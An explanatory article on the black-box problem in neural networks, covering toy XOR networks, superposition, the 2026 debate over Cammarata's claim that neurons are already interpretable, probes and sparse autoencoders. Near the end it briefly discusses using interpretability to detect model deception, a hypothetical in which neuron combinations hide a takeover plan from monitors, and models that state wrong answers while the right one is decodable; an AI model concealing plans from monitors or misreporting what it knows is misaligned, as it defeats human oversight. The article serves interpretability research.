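# The black box problem in AI, and the case for preparing for both good and bad outcomes

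## What does it mean to call an AI system a black box?

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose inner workings they cannot see or do not understand. The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems are black boxes in the second sense. Their developers can see, copy and change every number inside them, but usually cannot say why a system gave one answer and not another. This black box problem affects how far people can trust AI systems, what they can find out about a decision a machine made about them, and how governments can write rules for products that their makers do not fully understand. It also underlies a broader dispute over whether societies should prepare for both large benefits and large harms from a technology whose behaviour they cannot reliably predict.

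The phrase grew out of radar research in the Second World War, when engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology housed amplifiers, receivers and filters in black-speckled cases. W. Ross Ashby, one of the founders of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback), devoted a chapter of a 1956 book to the idea. He imagined an experimenter with a sealed device from an alien source. The experimenter flips its switches, pushes its buttons, records what happens, and gradually builds a model that predicts the device's behaviour without opening it. According to Longo and Kudina (2026), in *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations*, the law professor Frank Pasquale popularised the term for algorithms. Pasquale uses it in two senses at once: a recorder that logs what people do, and a system whose workings stay secret or unknown.

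### Neural networks and their training

Nearly all the AI systems at issue are neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units. Each unit multiplies each of its input numbers by a stored number called a weight, adds up the results along with another stored number called a bias, and passes the total through a simple function. The result is the unit's activation, which becomes an input to other units. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, though people often call all of them "weights". In ordinary use, the parameters stay fixed while the activations change with every input to the network.

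*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) traces the word "neural" in "neural network" to a simplified model of the biological neuron that McCulloch and Pitts published in 1943. It adds that modern language processing no longer draws on the biology.

A training procedure sets the network's parameters, rather than a person entering them by hand. Developers choose how to arrange the units, fill the parameters with random numbers, and start the procedure. It runs an example through the network and measures how far the output is from the desired one. It then calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each parameter would reduce the error, adjusts them all accordingly, and moves on to the next examples. After an enormous number of rounds, the errors are small, and the developers stop training and keep the resulting parameters.

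A large language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text, and then train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time.

### A network small enough to read

Two inputs and three units are enough to show where the difficulty lies. Let each of the inputs x1 and x2 be either 0 or 1. The function ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The whole network is then:

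```
h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 - 1)
output = h1 - 2*h2
```

The network has nine parameters: four weights on the inputs, all equal to 1; two weights leading to the output, 1 and −2; and three biases, 0, −1 and 0. *XOR Problem & ReLU Networks* (Ma, 2025) takes this standard teaching example from the textbook *Deep Learning* by Ian Goodfellow and others. The network has only four possible inputs, so it is easy to run them all.

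| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1, a function logicians call "exclusive or", or XOR. The completed table also makes the method clear. The unit h1 counts how many inputs are on, and h2 is zero unless both are on, in which case the −2 cancels the count.

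All nine numbers were visible from the start, but a reader still had to run the cases and look for a pattern to find the rule "exactly one of the two." No single number represents that rule, and the role of the −2 depends on what h1 and h2 do.

Watching the outputs alone would not have settled the matter either. A second network, with h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1) and output h1 + h2, gives the same four answers but computes them differently, by measuring the gap between the inputs. If both inputs are 0.5, the first network outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. A tester who has tried only zeros and ones cannot tell which network she has, so she cannot predict how it will respond to an unusual input. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved a general version of this for electrical networks, showing that indefinitely many internal structures can produce any given pattern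 of outward behaviour. This is a large part of why people want to look inside AI systems.

The example also helps explain why networks have intermediate units. Yang (2025), in *XOR, perceptron, and Multi-layer Neural Networks*, points out that a perceptron, an early network with a single layer, cannot compute XOR because it can only separate "yes" cases from "no" cases with a straight line. If the four inputs are placed at the corners of a square, the two "yes" cases are diagonally opposite each other, so no single line can separate them from the "no" cases. The intermediate units transform the inputs so that a line can. According to *Breaking Through*, a textbook chapter on networks with several layers, people in 1969 could already design such a network by hand if they knew the function they wanted, but they had no broadly effective way to find the numbers automatically. Training now finds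 them, so there is no longer a designer who chose the numbers and can explain what they are for.

### Scaling up to a trillion parameters

Suppose the network had a trillion parameters instead of nine. Someone who read one parameter per second, without sleeping, would need about 31,700 years to read them all. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton calls a model "simulatable" if a person can take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in a reasonable time. A person could do that for the three-line network but not for the one with a trillion parameters.

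In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), the philosopher Kathleen Creel objects to Lipton's test because following one input through to one output does not amount to understanding the whole model. Even a reader with unlimited time would finish with a very long list of sums and no account of what they achieve together. Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, describes the same problem at the level of single neurons. The early steps of a network turn something recognisable, such as the colour code for red, into numbers, and later steps mix those numbers with many others, until nobody can tell what a value of 0.42 at neuron 456 refers to. Many researchers suspect that a single neuron often represents several unrelated things at once, a hypothesis called superposition.

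There is also no equivalent of XOR's four-row table for a task like "summarise this financial document well". Nobody can write that function down in advance, which is why developers train a model to do it.

Dario Amodei, the head of Claude's developer, Anthropic, contrasts AI systems with ordinary software in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. A food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that feature. When a language model picks one word over another in a summary, nobody can point to a comparable decision. Amodei borrows his co-founder Chris Olah's phrase that such systems are "grown more than they are built", and compares the developer to a gardener. The developer chooses the network's layout, the kind of data and the learning procedure, much as a gardener chooses the species, water, light and trellis, but nobody plans the exact form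 of the result in either case. The comparison accurately describes who decided what, but it does not settle whether the result is beyond understanding, since botanists understand a good deal about plants they did not design.

### Secrecy, lack of expertise and mismatch

In 2016, the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons people complain of black boxes. The first is secrecy, as when a lender treats its scoring formula as a trade secret or a government will not say how it ranks benefit claims for investigation. The second is lack of expertise. Publicly available code may still mean nothing to a judge or a patient, and Creel notes that scientists have the same problem when they use off-the-shelf software from outside their own field. The third is a mismatch between the mathematics of machine learning, which adjusts a huge number of quantities together, and what Burrell, as quoted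 by Creel, calls "the demands of human-scale reasoning". This mismatch affects the engineers who built the system as much as anyone else.

Each reason calls for a different remedy. Disclosure addresses secrecy, and teaching or hired experts address lack of expertise. Neither helps much with mismatch, so the remaining remedy is research. Opacity can usefully be treated as a relation between a system and a person. In a definition that Creel cites, the philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process opaque to somebody at a given time if that person does not then know everything relevant about it. A system can therefore be opaque to its users but clear to its makers, as commercial software normally is. Large neural networks are unusual because they are opaque to both.

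Some companies publish the weights of their models for anyone to download. This removes much of the secrecy, though a company can still keep the training data to itself. Any outsider with enough computing power can then run the model and record each activation. But the outsider, like the developer, then has all the numbers and no explanation of what they do. Publication doesn't close this gap in understanding, but it lets many more people work on it. *Seeing without knowing*, by Ananny and Crawford, criticises the habit of equating being able to see a system with knowing how it works and being able to govern it, and published weights illustrate that mistake well.

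Some writers think these systems could not do what they do without that mismatch. Longo and Kudina, following earlier work, argue that machine learning finds patterns across more dimensions than human intuition can follow, so its opacity is a condition of its usefulness. Demichelis argues similarly that a network with rigid, readable rules would lose the flexibility that makes it useful. This may well be true of rules that a person imposes beforehand, but it is less clear that it rules out a readable description that someone works out afterwards. Finding the description "exactly one of the two" for the three-line network did not make the network simpler or less capable.

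### Which part nobody understands

"We don't know how AI works" can mean several things, and Creel's paper helps distinguish them by naming three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency means knowing which algorithm a system carries out, in the sense of the high-level rules that take it from input to output. Structural transparency means knowing how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency means knowing what happened on one occasion, with the actual hardware and data. In the three-line network, the algorithm is "exactly one of the two", the structure is the counting and cancelling, and the last row of the table describes one run.

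Creel's examples come largely from science, and several involve no machine learning. Climate modellers join submodels of oceans, ice and clouds with local patches that make the combined model run but have no theoretical justification. After enough patches, the program may no longer carry out the algorithm described on paper. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same calculation through two standard software packages, compared the results, and found coding errors that their field had not known about. In balloon-borne telescopes, cosmic rays flip bits in the equipment and corrupt the data, which reading the code would not reveal. Creel concludes that a system can have any one of these kinds of transparency without the others. She disagrees with Humphreys, who expected that a program would become clear as a whole once people could examine it step by step.

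Under this scheme, a large neural network is transparent in some respects and opaque in others. Anyone with the weights and the input can trace a run. The code that does the multiplying is short by the standards of commercial software, and engineers know it well. They also know the learning algorithm, the procedure that adjusted the parameters during training. They don't know the learned algorithm, the method the finished network uses to get from a question to an answer. Creel makes the same distinction, noting that an observer with the weights and the image can follow every unit's response and still not know why the network classified the image correctly or how much each unit contributed. So a person who says that nobody knows how these systems work and a person who replies that it is all just multiplication and addition can both be right, because they are talking about different algorithms.

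### Transparency, interpretability and explainability

Writers often use "transparency," "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably. In law and policy, transparency usually means that whoever holds information discloses it to others. Creel sets a higher standard, defining transparency as knowledge that somebody actually has. Interpretability is the study of how a model produces its outputs, in terms people can understand. Explainability concerns giving a person a reason for an output, often through a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces afterwards without changing the model.

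Suppose a bank uses a neural network to decide on loans. If the bank publishes the weights, it has been transparent. If a researcher studies those weights and finds a group of units that responds to missed payments, she has done interpretability work. If the bank sends a rejected applicant a letter giving his missed payments as the reason, he has an explanation, but it could be wrong even if the weights are public and the researcher's finding is correct. Demichelis calls an account of one person's case, such as the letter, "local" and an account of how the model works in general, such as the researcher's finding, "global". The two can complement each other.

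Demichelis distinguishes the two words differently. He reserves "explainability" for the unambiguous kind of account that mathematics gives, and thinks neural networks will only ever allow interpretation, which is partial and open to dispute. He argues by analogy with maps. A map at a scale of one to one would be perfectly accurate but useless, so a useful account of a model has to leave things out, and what it leaves out may matter. The small network partly supports him. "Exactly one of the two" is a complete account for zeros and ones but gives no guidance about an input of 0.5. Still, it is a very good account, and it took a few minutes to find. Learning how much an account of a large network would have to leave out requires examining networks, and an argument about maps can't settle it.

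Longo and Kudina object more fundamentally that the black box metaphor makes people look in the wrong place. They think people who call for opening the box confuse how a system works with what is at stake in it. They point to gig workers who learned to game surge pricing on ride-sharing apps without seeing Uber's algorithm. They are surely right that people can judge and contest a system without knowing its weights. But the drivers' knowledge is the kind Ashby described, a model built from inputs and outputs. Such a model works as long as conditions stay roughly the same, and the two small networks that agreed on every zero and one show how it can fail.

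### Whether this has happened before

Amodei calls the lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". The policy writer Dean Ball disagreed in October 2026 in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He accepts that neural networks are grown like a plant rather than constructed like a bridge. But he writes that people knew steam engines worked long before they understood the underlying mechanics, and that scientific inquiry into that question eventually produced thermodynamics. He sees interpretability research as a similar pursuit.

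This is a fair objection to the word "unprecedented". People have often used things first and explained them later, as doctors have with drugs whose mechanism nobody knew. Amodei partly concedes the point in a footnote, where he lists economies, snowflakes and brain development among the many systems that people understand in principle but not in detail. The steam engine is also somewhat encouraging, because it suggests that ignorance of how a working machine works can be temporary.

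The comparison with steam engines is weaker as reassurance. A steam engine's builder made the cylinder, piston and valves and could have said what each was for, but he lacked a general theory of heat and work. A neural network's developer understands the general training procedure fairly well but has very little idea what most of the network's parts do. Thermodynamics also applied to every engine, whereas a general theory of how training shapes networks would be useful but might not tell anyone which method a particular model had learned for a particular task. And because an engine does one kind of work, its owner knows roughly what sort of failure to look for, while people use general language models for purposes their developers never listed.

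Ball observes that neural network researchers have an advantage over most natural scientists, who struggle to get their data. The researchers have "perfect information" about what goes on inside a network and need only make sense of it. However, they may have less time to do so. In April 2025 Amodei said he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in advanced models within five to ten years, but he also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

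## Why are neural networks hard to read, and are they as tangled as was thought?

The natural way to read a large network is one unit at a time. A researcher picks a unit, or neuron, collects the inputs that give it a high activation, and looks for what they have in common. This works on the three-line network, where each unit has a job that is easy to name. If the same were true of large networks, reading one would take a very long time but wouldn't be especially mysterious. From 2020 onwards most researchers in the field concluded that it wasn't true of them, but since October 2026 the same researchers have been arguing about whether that conclusion was a mistake.

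### The cat-and-car neuron

The best-known example comes from InceptionV1, a Google image-recognition network from 2014. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found that many of its neurons made sense on inspection. They could trace a dog-head detector back to neurons for eyes, snout, fur and tongue. But one neuron responded strongly to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. They called neurons that respond to several unrelated things polysemantic. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, gives what became the standard reading, that cats and cars had no underlying feature in common, as far as anyone could tell, and the neuron had simply come to respond to both.

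*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) lists similar neurons found in ResNet50, another image classifier. One responds to lipstick and wild boars, another to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks, and a third to hedge mazes and toy-sized terriers.

A researcher can't tell from a high activation in a neuron like this whether the picture contains a cat or a car. The ambiguity also spreads, because any later neuron that takes this one as input is responding to "cat or car" as well.

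### Five features in two neurons

The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by having unrelated features share neurons. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is French", that the network represents internally. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that very small networks use superposition under some conditions. In the paper's simplest case, a network is trained to compress five features into two neurons and then recover all five.

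The activations of two neurons can be drawn on a sheet of paper, one as the horizontal position and the other as the vertical. Each feature gets an arrow of length one. When several features are active, the network adds their arrows. To recover a feature, it measures how far the total extends along that feature's arrow, and ReLU turns any negative result into zero. Two arrows at right angles don't affect each other's readings, but a flat sheet has room for only two arrows at right angles.

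Elhage and colleagues varied how often the features were active in the training data. When the features were usually active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When they were rarer, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite arrows. When they were rarer still, it kept all five, spaced evenly like the corners of a pentagon.

Neighbouring arrows in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and the others are 144 degrees apart. The overlap between two arrows of length one is the cosine of the angle between them, so neighbours overlap by cos 72° = 0.31 and the others by cos 144° = −0.81. The readings after ReLU, for three combinations of active features, are:

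| Active features | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |

When only feature 1 is active, ReLU sets the two readings of −0.81 to zero but leaves a false reading of 0.31 on each neighbour. If every arrow is about 20% longer and the network subtracts 0.45 from each reading before applying ReLU, feature 1 reads almost exactly 1 and the other four read zero. Two neurons can therefore represent five features, at least when each feature is either fully on or fully off.

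The last row shows how the scheme fails. Features 1 and 3 are active, but feature 2, which is absent, has the strongest reading. The adjustment makes this worse by removing the two correct readings and leaving the false one.

How much this matters depends on how often features are active together. If each of the five is active half the time, independently of the others, then two or more are active on 81% of inputs and the pentagon is useless. If each is active 1% of the time, two or more are active on about one input in a thousand, and an occasional garbled reading is worth accepting for three extra features. Many real features are rare. Few photographs contain a snail, for example, and few sentences mention Colorado. Real layers also have thousands of neurons, and the number of arrows that fit with only slight overlap grows very quickly with the number of neurons.

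A researcher would learn little from single neurons in a network like this. If arrow 1 points along the horizontal axis, the vertical neuron has an activation of 0.95 for feature 2 and 0.59 for feature 3. If feature 2 is a cat's face and feature 3 is the front of a car, that neuron responds to both. The pairing would be arbitrary, because rotating the whole pentagon changes which features share a neuron but leaves every overlap between features the same. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* gives this freedom to rotate the axes as the basic reason neurons are polysemantic. It adds that functions like ReLU, which act on each neuron separately, push networks somewhat towards aligning features with neurons.

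If large networks work this way, researchers have to find the arrows before they can study the network. Much of the field therefore turned to training a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to find the arrows.

But a toy network can show only that superposition is possible. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review of the field, still calls superposition in language models a hypothesis. It notes that polysemantic neurons don't prove it, because work from 2024 produced them in networks with at least as many neurons as features. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves that, for rare, distinct features and activations that can't be negative, the best arrangement gives each feature its own neuron when there are enough neurons, and spreads features across neurons when there are too few. On that account, how tangled real networks are depends largely on whether they have too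 few neurons.

### Cammarata's rereading

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at the interpretability startup Goodfire, published a long, informal essay called *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues, as a working hypothesis, that he and the rest of the field had misread their own evidence. He claims that most neurons in modern networks have one main job that a person can understand, so researchers can study the network directly without first training another one to untangle it.

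Cammarata now says the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape, which appears in both a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes lower its activation. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it responds to pool tables but not to a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Cammarata says InceptionV1 contains more than a hundred such neurons, which detect a pose or outline shared by cars, dogs and other objects.

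"V shape" is a better description than "cats and cars" because it also covers pool tables, which the old description gave no reason to expect, but it leaves some ambiguity. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, an aggregator's report, says Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape. A researcher who sees a high activation can infer that the picture probably contains something pointed, but not whether it is a cat.

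The other classic example was a circuit, a set of connected neurons that together carry out some step. In *Zoom In*, a car feature appeared to spread into a group of dog neurons, and the researchers took this to mean that the network was storing "car" where later neurons could retrieve it. Cammarata now says no later neuron reads that combination. He adds that this was the only such circuit he ever saw and that, to his knowledge, nobody has published another.

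Cammarata's strongest evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. In the original, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He trained a version of the same size on the same data, but added design improvements that engineers have since adopted to help deep layers learn. By his count, 99 to 100% of the last layer's neurons in the new version are easy to interpret. The field's understanding of superposition would not have predicted this, because the new version was no larger than the original.

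He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, which separated into neurons for particular cars as the network grew. If lack of room forced unrelated features together, the smallest versions should instead have had the strangest mixtures. The toy model could not have shown this merging of similar features, because its five features were independent random numbers, whereas in real images a hatchback and an estate car look mostly alike. This seems to be a gap in the older argument. However, the retraining results concern a single family of image networks, and he both trained them and judged which neurons were easy to interpret.

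Architecture also affects how easy language models are to read. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* describes an earlier experiment in which researchers replaced the function inside each neuron. The share of neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear hypothesis about what the neuron does rose from 35% to 60%, with no loss of performance. However, the change may have made some of the remaining features harder to find.

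### Related meanings and unrelated ones

Some neurons do respond to things that look unrelated, and Cammarata explains most of these through what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts to detect things related to what it already detects, then things related to those. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The texts it responds to would seem unrelated to someone who saw only the finished neuron, but someone who had watched it develop would see that each step was reasonable.

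Bad tools can create the same impression. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes Cammarata on a neuron that mostly fired on "pr" but also on apparently random strings in web addresses. The strings were encoded text, and Cammarata found "pr" words when he decoded them. Another neuron, associated with the Titanic, seemed to have unrelated functions because the software showed only the text before each activation. It was often active when the next word was "boat".

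These are good corrections, but they also make the claim harder to test. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", as quoted by IBTimes UK. He thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. His objection is understandable, because a patient enough person can find something in common between almost any two things, and Cammarata advises people to keep looking for it. Cammarata is open about this, saying that polysemanticity is often a claim about the observer, who has not yet found a good explanation.

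The two sides are partly asking different questions. Recursive generalization explains why "diy" and "do it yourself" share a neuron, which is encouraging because it means the sharing is not arbitrary. But when a neuron has two related meanings, a high activation is still ambiguous about which one is in the current text, even if there is a sensible reason the neuron has both. A fair test would be to write down a description of the neuron first and then check how well it predicts the neuron's activations on new text.

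### From 1.7% to 90%

In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a language model published by the Chinese company Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. He says he found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters.

A neuron pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. ReLU never produces a negative number, so the neurons in the three-line network have only one pole. Neurons in most recent language models multiply two numbers together, so their activations can have either sign. The audit counts the two poles separately. If a neuron responded to tax law when its activation was positive and to birdsong when it was negative, the audit would count two clean poles, whereas a count of whole neurons would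 find one polysemantic neuron.

The essay contrasts the 90% with 1.7%, the share of neurons that Cammarata's own 2023 project at OpenAI found interpretable by its most generous measure. In that project, GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and older model. The two figures therefore differ in the model, the tools, what was counted and the standard for success. Mowshowitz, who calls the essay a solid contribution that is in some ways overstated, also warns that the figures are not directly comparable.

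Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have just one main meaning. The sample's margin of error is about four percentage points, far too small to explain the increase from 1.7%. Since most of the overall rise appears on the same model, the newer model explains only a modest part of it. Better tools and a more lenient standard must explain the rest, but nobody has separated their effects.

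Other results show how much the standard for judging neurons matters. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on their rubric, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. That is hard to reconcile with the 35% in the SoLU experiment unless the raters applied different standards. Only nine months before Cammarata's essay, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) broke language-model activations down into components and grouped them by meaning in *NeuronScope*. They reported polysemanticity that single explanations had missed.

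*Sparse Transformer* (2026) applies a more mechanical test to a language model designed so that only a few neurons are active at once. An AI model describes a neuron from the texts that activate it most, then uses the description to sort 20 new examples, half of which activate the neuron. Guessing would score 0.5. The sparse design scored 0.866, reportedly 43% better than an ordinary network of similar ability, which implies that the ordinary network scored only about 0.61. This supports Cammarata's view that design affects how readable neurons are. The ordinary network's low score casts some doubt on his word "already", though he could reply that the describing model was a weak tool.

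Cammarata makes many of these qualifications himself. The percentages depend on where he sets thresholds, how far he looks into weak activations, and what he counts as one thing. For instance, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him. About 97% of neurons in the sets he examined more closely were not arbitrary mixtures, counting only strong activations, but he notes that the samples were small. He would have preferred not to give a single score, but restored a rough one because early readers felt lost without it. He qualifies his claim that networks group only related things with "if not everywhere, then nearly enough", and calls the hope that this is most of what interpretability needs "highly speculative".

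### The technical paper and outside checks

The essay's promised technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, 2026), appeared on 10 November 2026. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rather than repeating the audit of Qwen3-32B. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture of experts, a model in which a component called a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of many specialised subnetworks.

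They first tested how many neurons matter at any moment. For each token, they switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts, and the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. They then grouped each neuron's activations into roles, based on which neurons drove it and which used its output. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the rest. They concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, including one of their own examples, a Colorado neuron with a rare second role involving tornadoes.

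The team also ran the kind of test that loose definitions need. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and another model used it to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This test is fairly easy, because random text seldom mentions Colorado, so even a crude description would do well. In a harder test, the team switched the neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair, which is good evidence that the descriptions capture something the model uses, though mainly for strong activations. Independent checks matter because the whole team works at Goodfire, which IBTimes UK says was worth $1.25 billion in February.

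*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested sparsity, the claim that few neurons matter at once, on 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has far more of them. The post also found that Goodfire's setup had left untouched one expert that handles every token. Counting that expert, the model in that setup kept about 18% of its active neurons rather than 7.8%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12%.

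The sparsity result therefore holds, but in weaker form. inneratom-ai is a newcomer whose work needs checking as well, and this test does not show what the neurons mean. The group has announced a labelling study to test the 90% figure. Nobody outside Goodfire appears to have repeated the audit, and it has not been peer reviewed.

Other work, some of it earlier, points the same way. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, presented at a major machine learning conference in 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that circuits made of neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of features from sparse autoencoders. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in an open model from Meta is active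 both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, it looks like a typical polysemantic neuron, but in both cases it adds the word "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compares neurons with the features of a transcoder, a second network trained to imitate one layer. The most active neurons explained most of the layer's computation and were about as easy to interpret as the transcoder's features. But the transcoder also represented many understandable concepts that no single neuron did. Neurons may therefore be readable, as Cammarata claims, without individually showing everything the network represents.

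### How far readable neurons would take researchers

An OpenAI employee who posts as roon thought the essay might be remembered as "a major moment in scientific history". Dean Ball was nearly as enthusiastic at first, but two days later he wrote in Hyperdimensional that Cammarata may well be wrong, either about his discovery or only about what it means.

The second possibility is more interesting because it could be true even if the results were replicated. Hindustan Times reports that Nanda's main worry is that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they have the whole picture. In his deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects forms part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks, so researchers could label both neurons accurately and still have no warning of the plan.

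In the Qwen3-32B audit, 2 to 4% of poles went unexplained. If the same were true of the neurons needed for one token in the largest Gemma 3 model, roughly 6,000 to 11,000 neurons would be unexplained at every token. This estimate is rough and combines figures from different models. Most of those neurons would probably be harmless, but someone checking a model for deception wants to know about the exceptions, and a high average doesn't help much with that.

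Cammarata replies that each neuron researchers explain makes others easier to explain, because it limits what its neighbours can be doing, as in a crossword. He adds that larger models have narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. He thinks explaining a whole network may be easier than explaining only the parts people care about most. This is plausible, and AI agents can now do much of the work, but it has less evidence behind it than the rest of his case. Larger models also need more neurons for each token, which makes the task harder.

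The choice of test inputs also matters. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) praises the Goodfire work but notes that nobody outside the large laboratories knows whether its methods work on those laboratories' unpublished designs. The post also says that people took up this research partly to explain and predict behaviour in situations nobody had foreseen. A description checked only on ordinary text may fail in those situations, much as the two small networks that agreed on every zero and one gave different answers at 0.5.

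Even a perfect set of labels for the neurons wouldn't explain the connections. In the three-line network, h1 means "how many inputs are on" and h2 means "both are on". Those labels are complete and correct, but neither contains the rule "exactly one of the two". That rule comes from the weight of −2 that the output puts on h2. With a weight of −1, the same two neurons would compute "at least one of the two" instead.

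## What can researchers see inside a model today?

Labels on single neurons leave out what the neurons do together, so most interpretability tools work on a whole layer at once. A layer's activations at each token form a long list of numbers, which researchers call a vector. Researchers can train a classifier on these vectors, split them into features, trace how features in one layer affect those in later layers, or change a vector and see how the output changes.

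### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from a model's activations. Suppose a company wants to know when a user has harmful intentions. Its researchers collect a few thousand prompts, label each one harmful or harmless, run them through the model, and save the activation vector x from a middle layer. They then look for a list of weights w and a number b such that w·x + b is positive for the harmful prompts and negative for the others. This is the same weighted sum that a unit computes, with b as the bias. The model doesn't change, and the finished probe takes very little compute to run.

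This simple method can work very well. In a project from March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect harmful intent. The probes were nearly perfect on unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a request to get it past a model's safety training.

Researchers have also read correct answers out of models that were giving wrong ones. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) studies models that make up an answer even though the right one can be decoded from their activations. Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, call such cases failures of honesty rather than accuracy. That description may be premature, because it assumes the model could have used the answer, which a probe can't establish.

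The three-line network shows why. We can add a unit, h3 = ReLU(x1 − x2), and set its weight on the output to zero. The unit is active only when the first input is on and the second is off, so a probe could detect that case with perfect accuracy. But the network gives the same answer whichever of the two inputs is on, and it doesn't use the information in h3.

The same doubt arises with real models. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), McCoy, Soulos and colleagues trained decoders on the vectors that seven language models produce at a full stop. For simple sentences such as "The photographer called the teacher", the decoders recovered the preceding sentence every time. But McCoy and colleagues point out that the decoders were new networks, so their success did not show that the language models themselves used the information.

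### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what somebody has thought to label. Researchers train sparse autoencoders in the hope of finding features that nobody listed beforehand. A basic version has two steps and a training target:

```
f    = ReLU(We*x + be)
x'   = Wd*f + bd
loss = (squared error between x and x') + λ*(sum of f)
```

We and Wd are tables of weights, and be and bd are lists of biases. The encoder turns the activation vector x into a much longer list f, with one number for each candidate feature. The decoder computes an approximation of x from f. Training reduces the squared error of this approximation plus a penalty on the total size of f, and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. ReLU keeps every entry of f at zero or above, and the penalty pushes most entries to zero, which is why the autoencoder is called "sparse".

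The pentagon example, in which five features share two neurons, shows why the penalty is needed. When only feature 1 is active, the neurons' activations are (1, 0). An autoencoder with the right five arrows can rebuild these from f1 = 1 alone, for a total feature activation of 1. It can also rebuild them from the two neighbouring features, 2 and 5, at about 1.62 each, for a total of 3.24. The squared error is zero in both cases, so only the penalty favours the first, which correctly identifies the active feature.

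In 2024, researchers at Anthropic used the method on one of the company's models and found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened the feature, the model's responses kept returning to the bridge. McCoy and colleagues cite this as an example of progress in locating concepts. Around the same time, Google DeepMind's interpretability team listed scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models as one of its two main goals.

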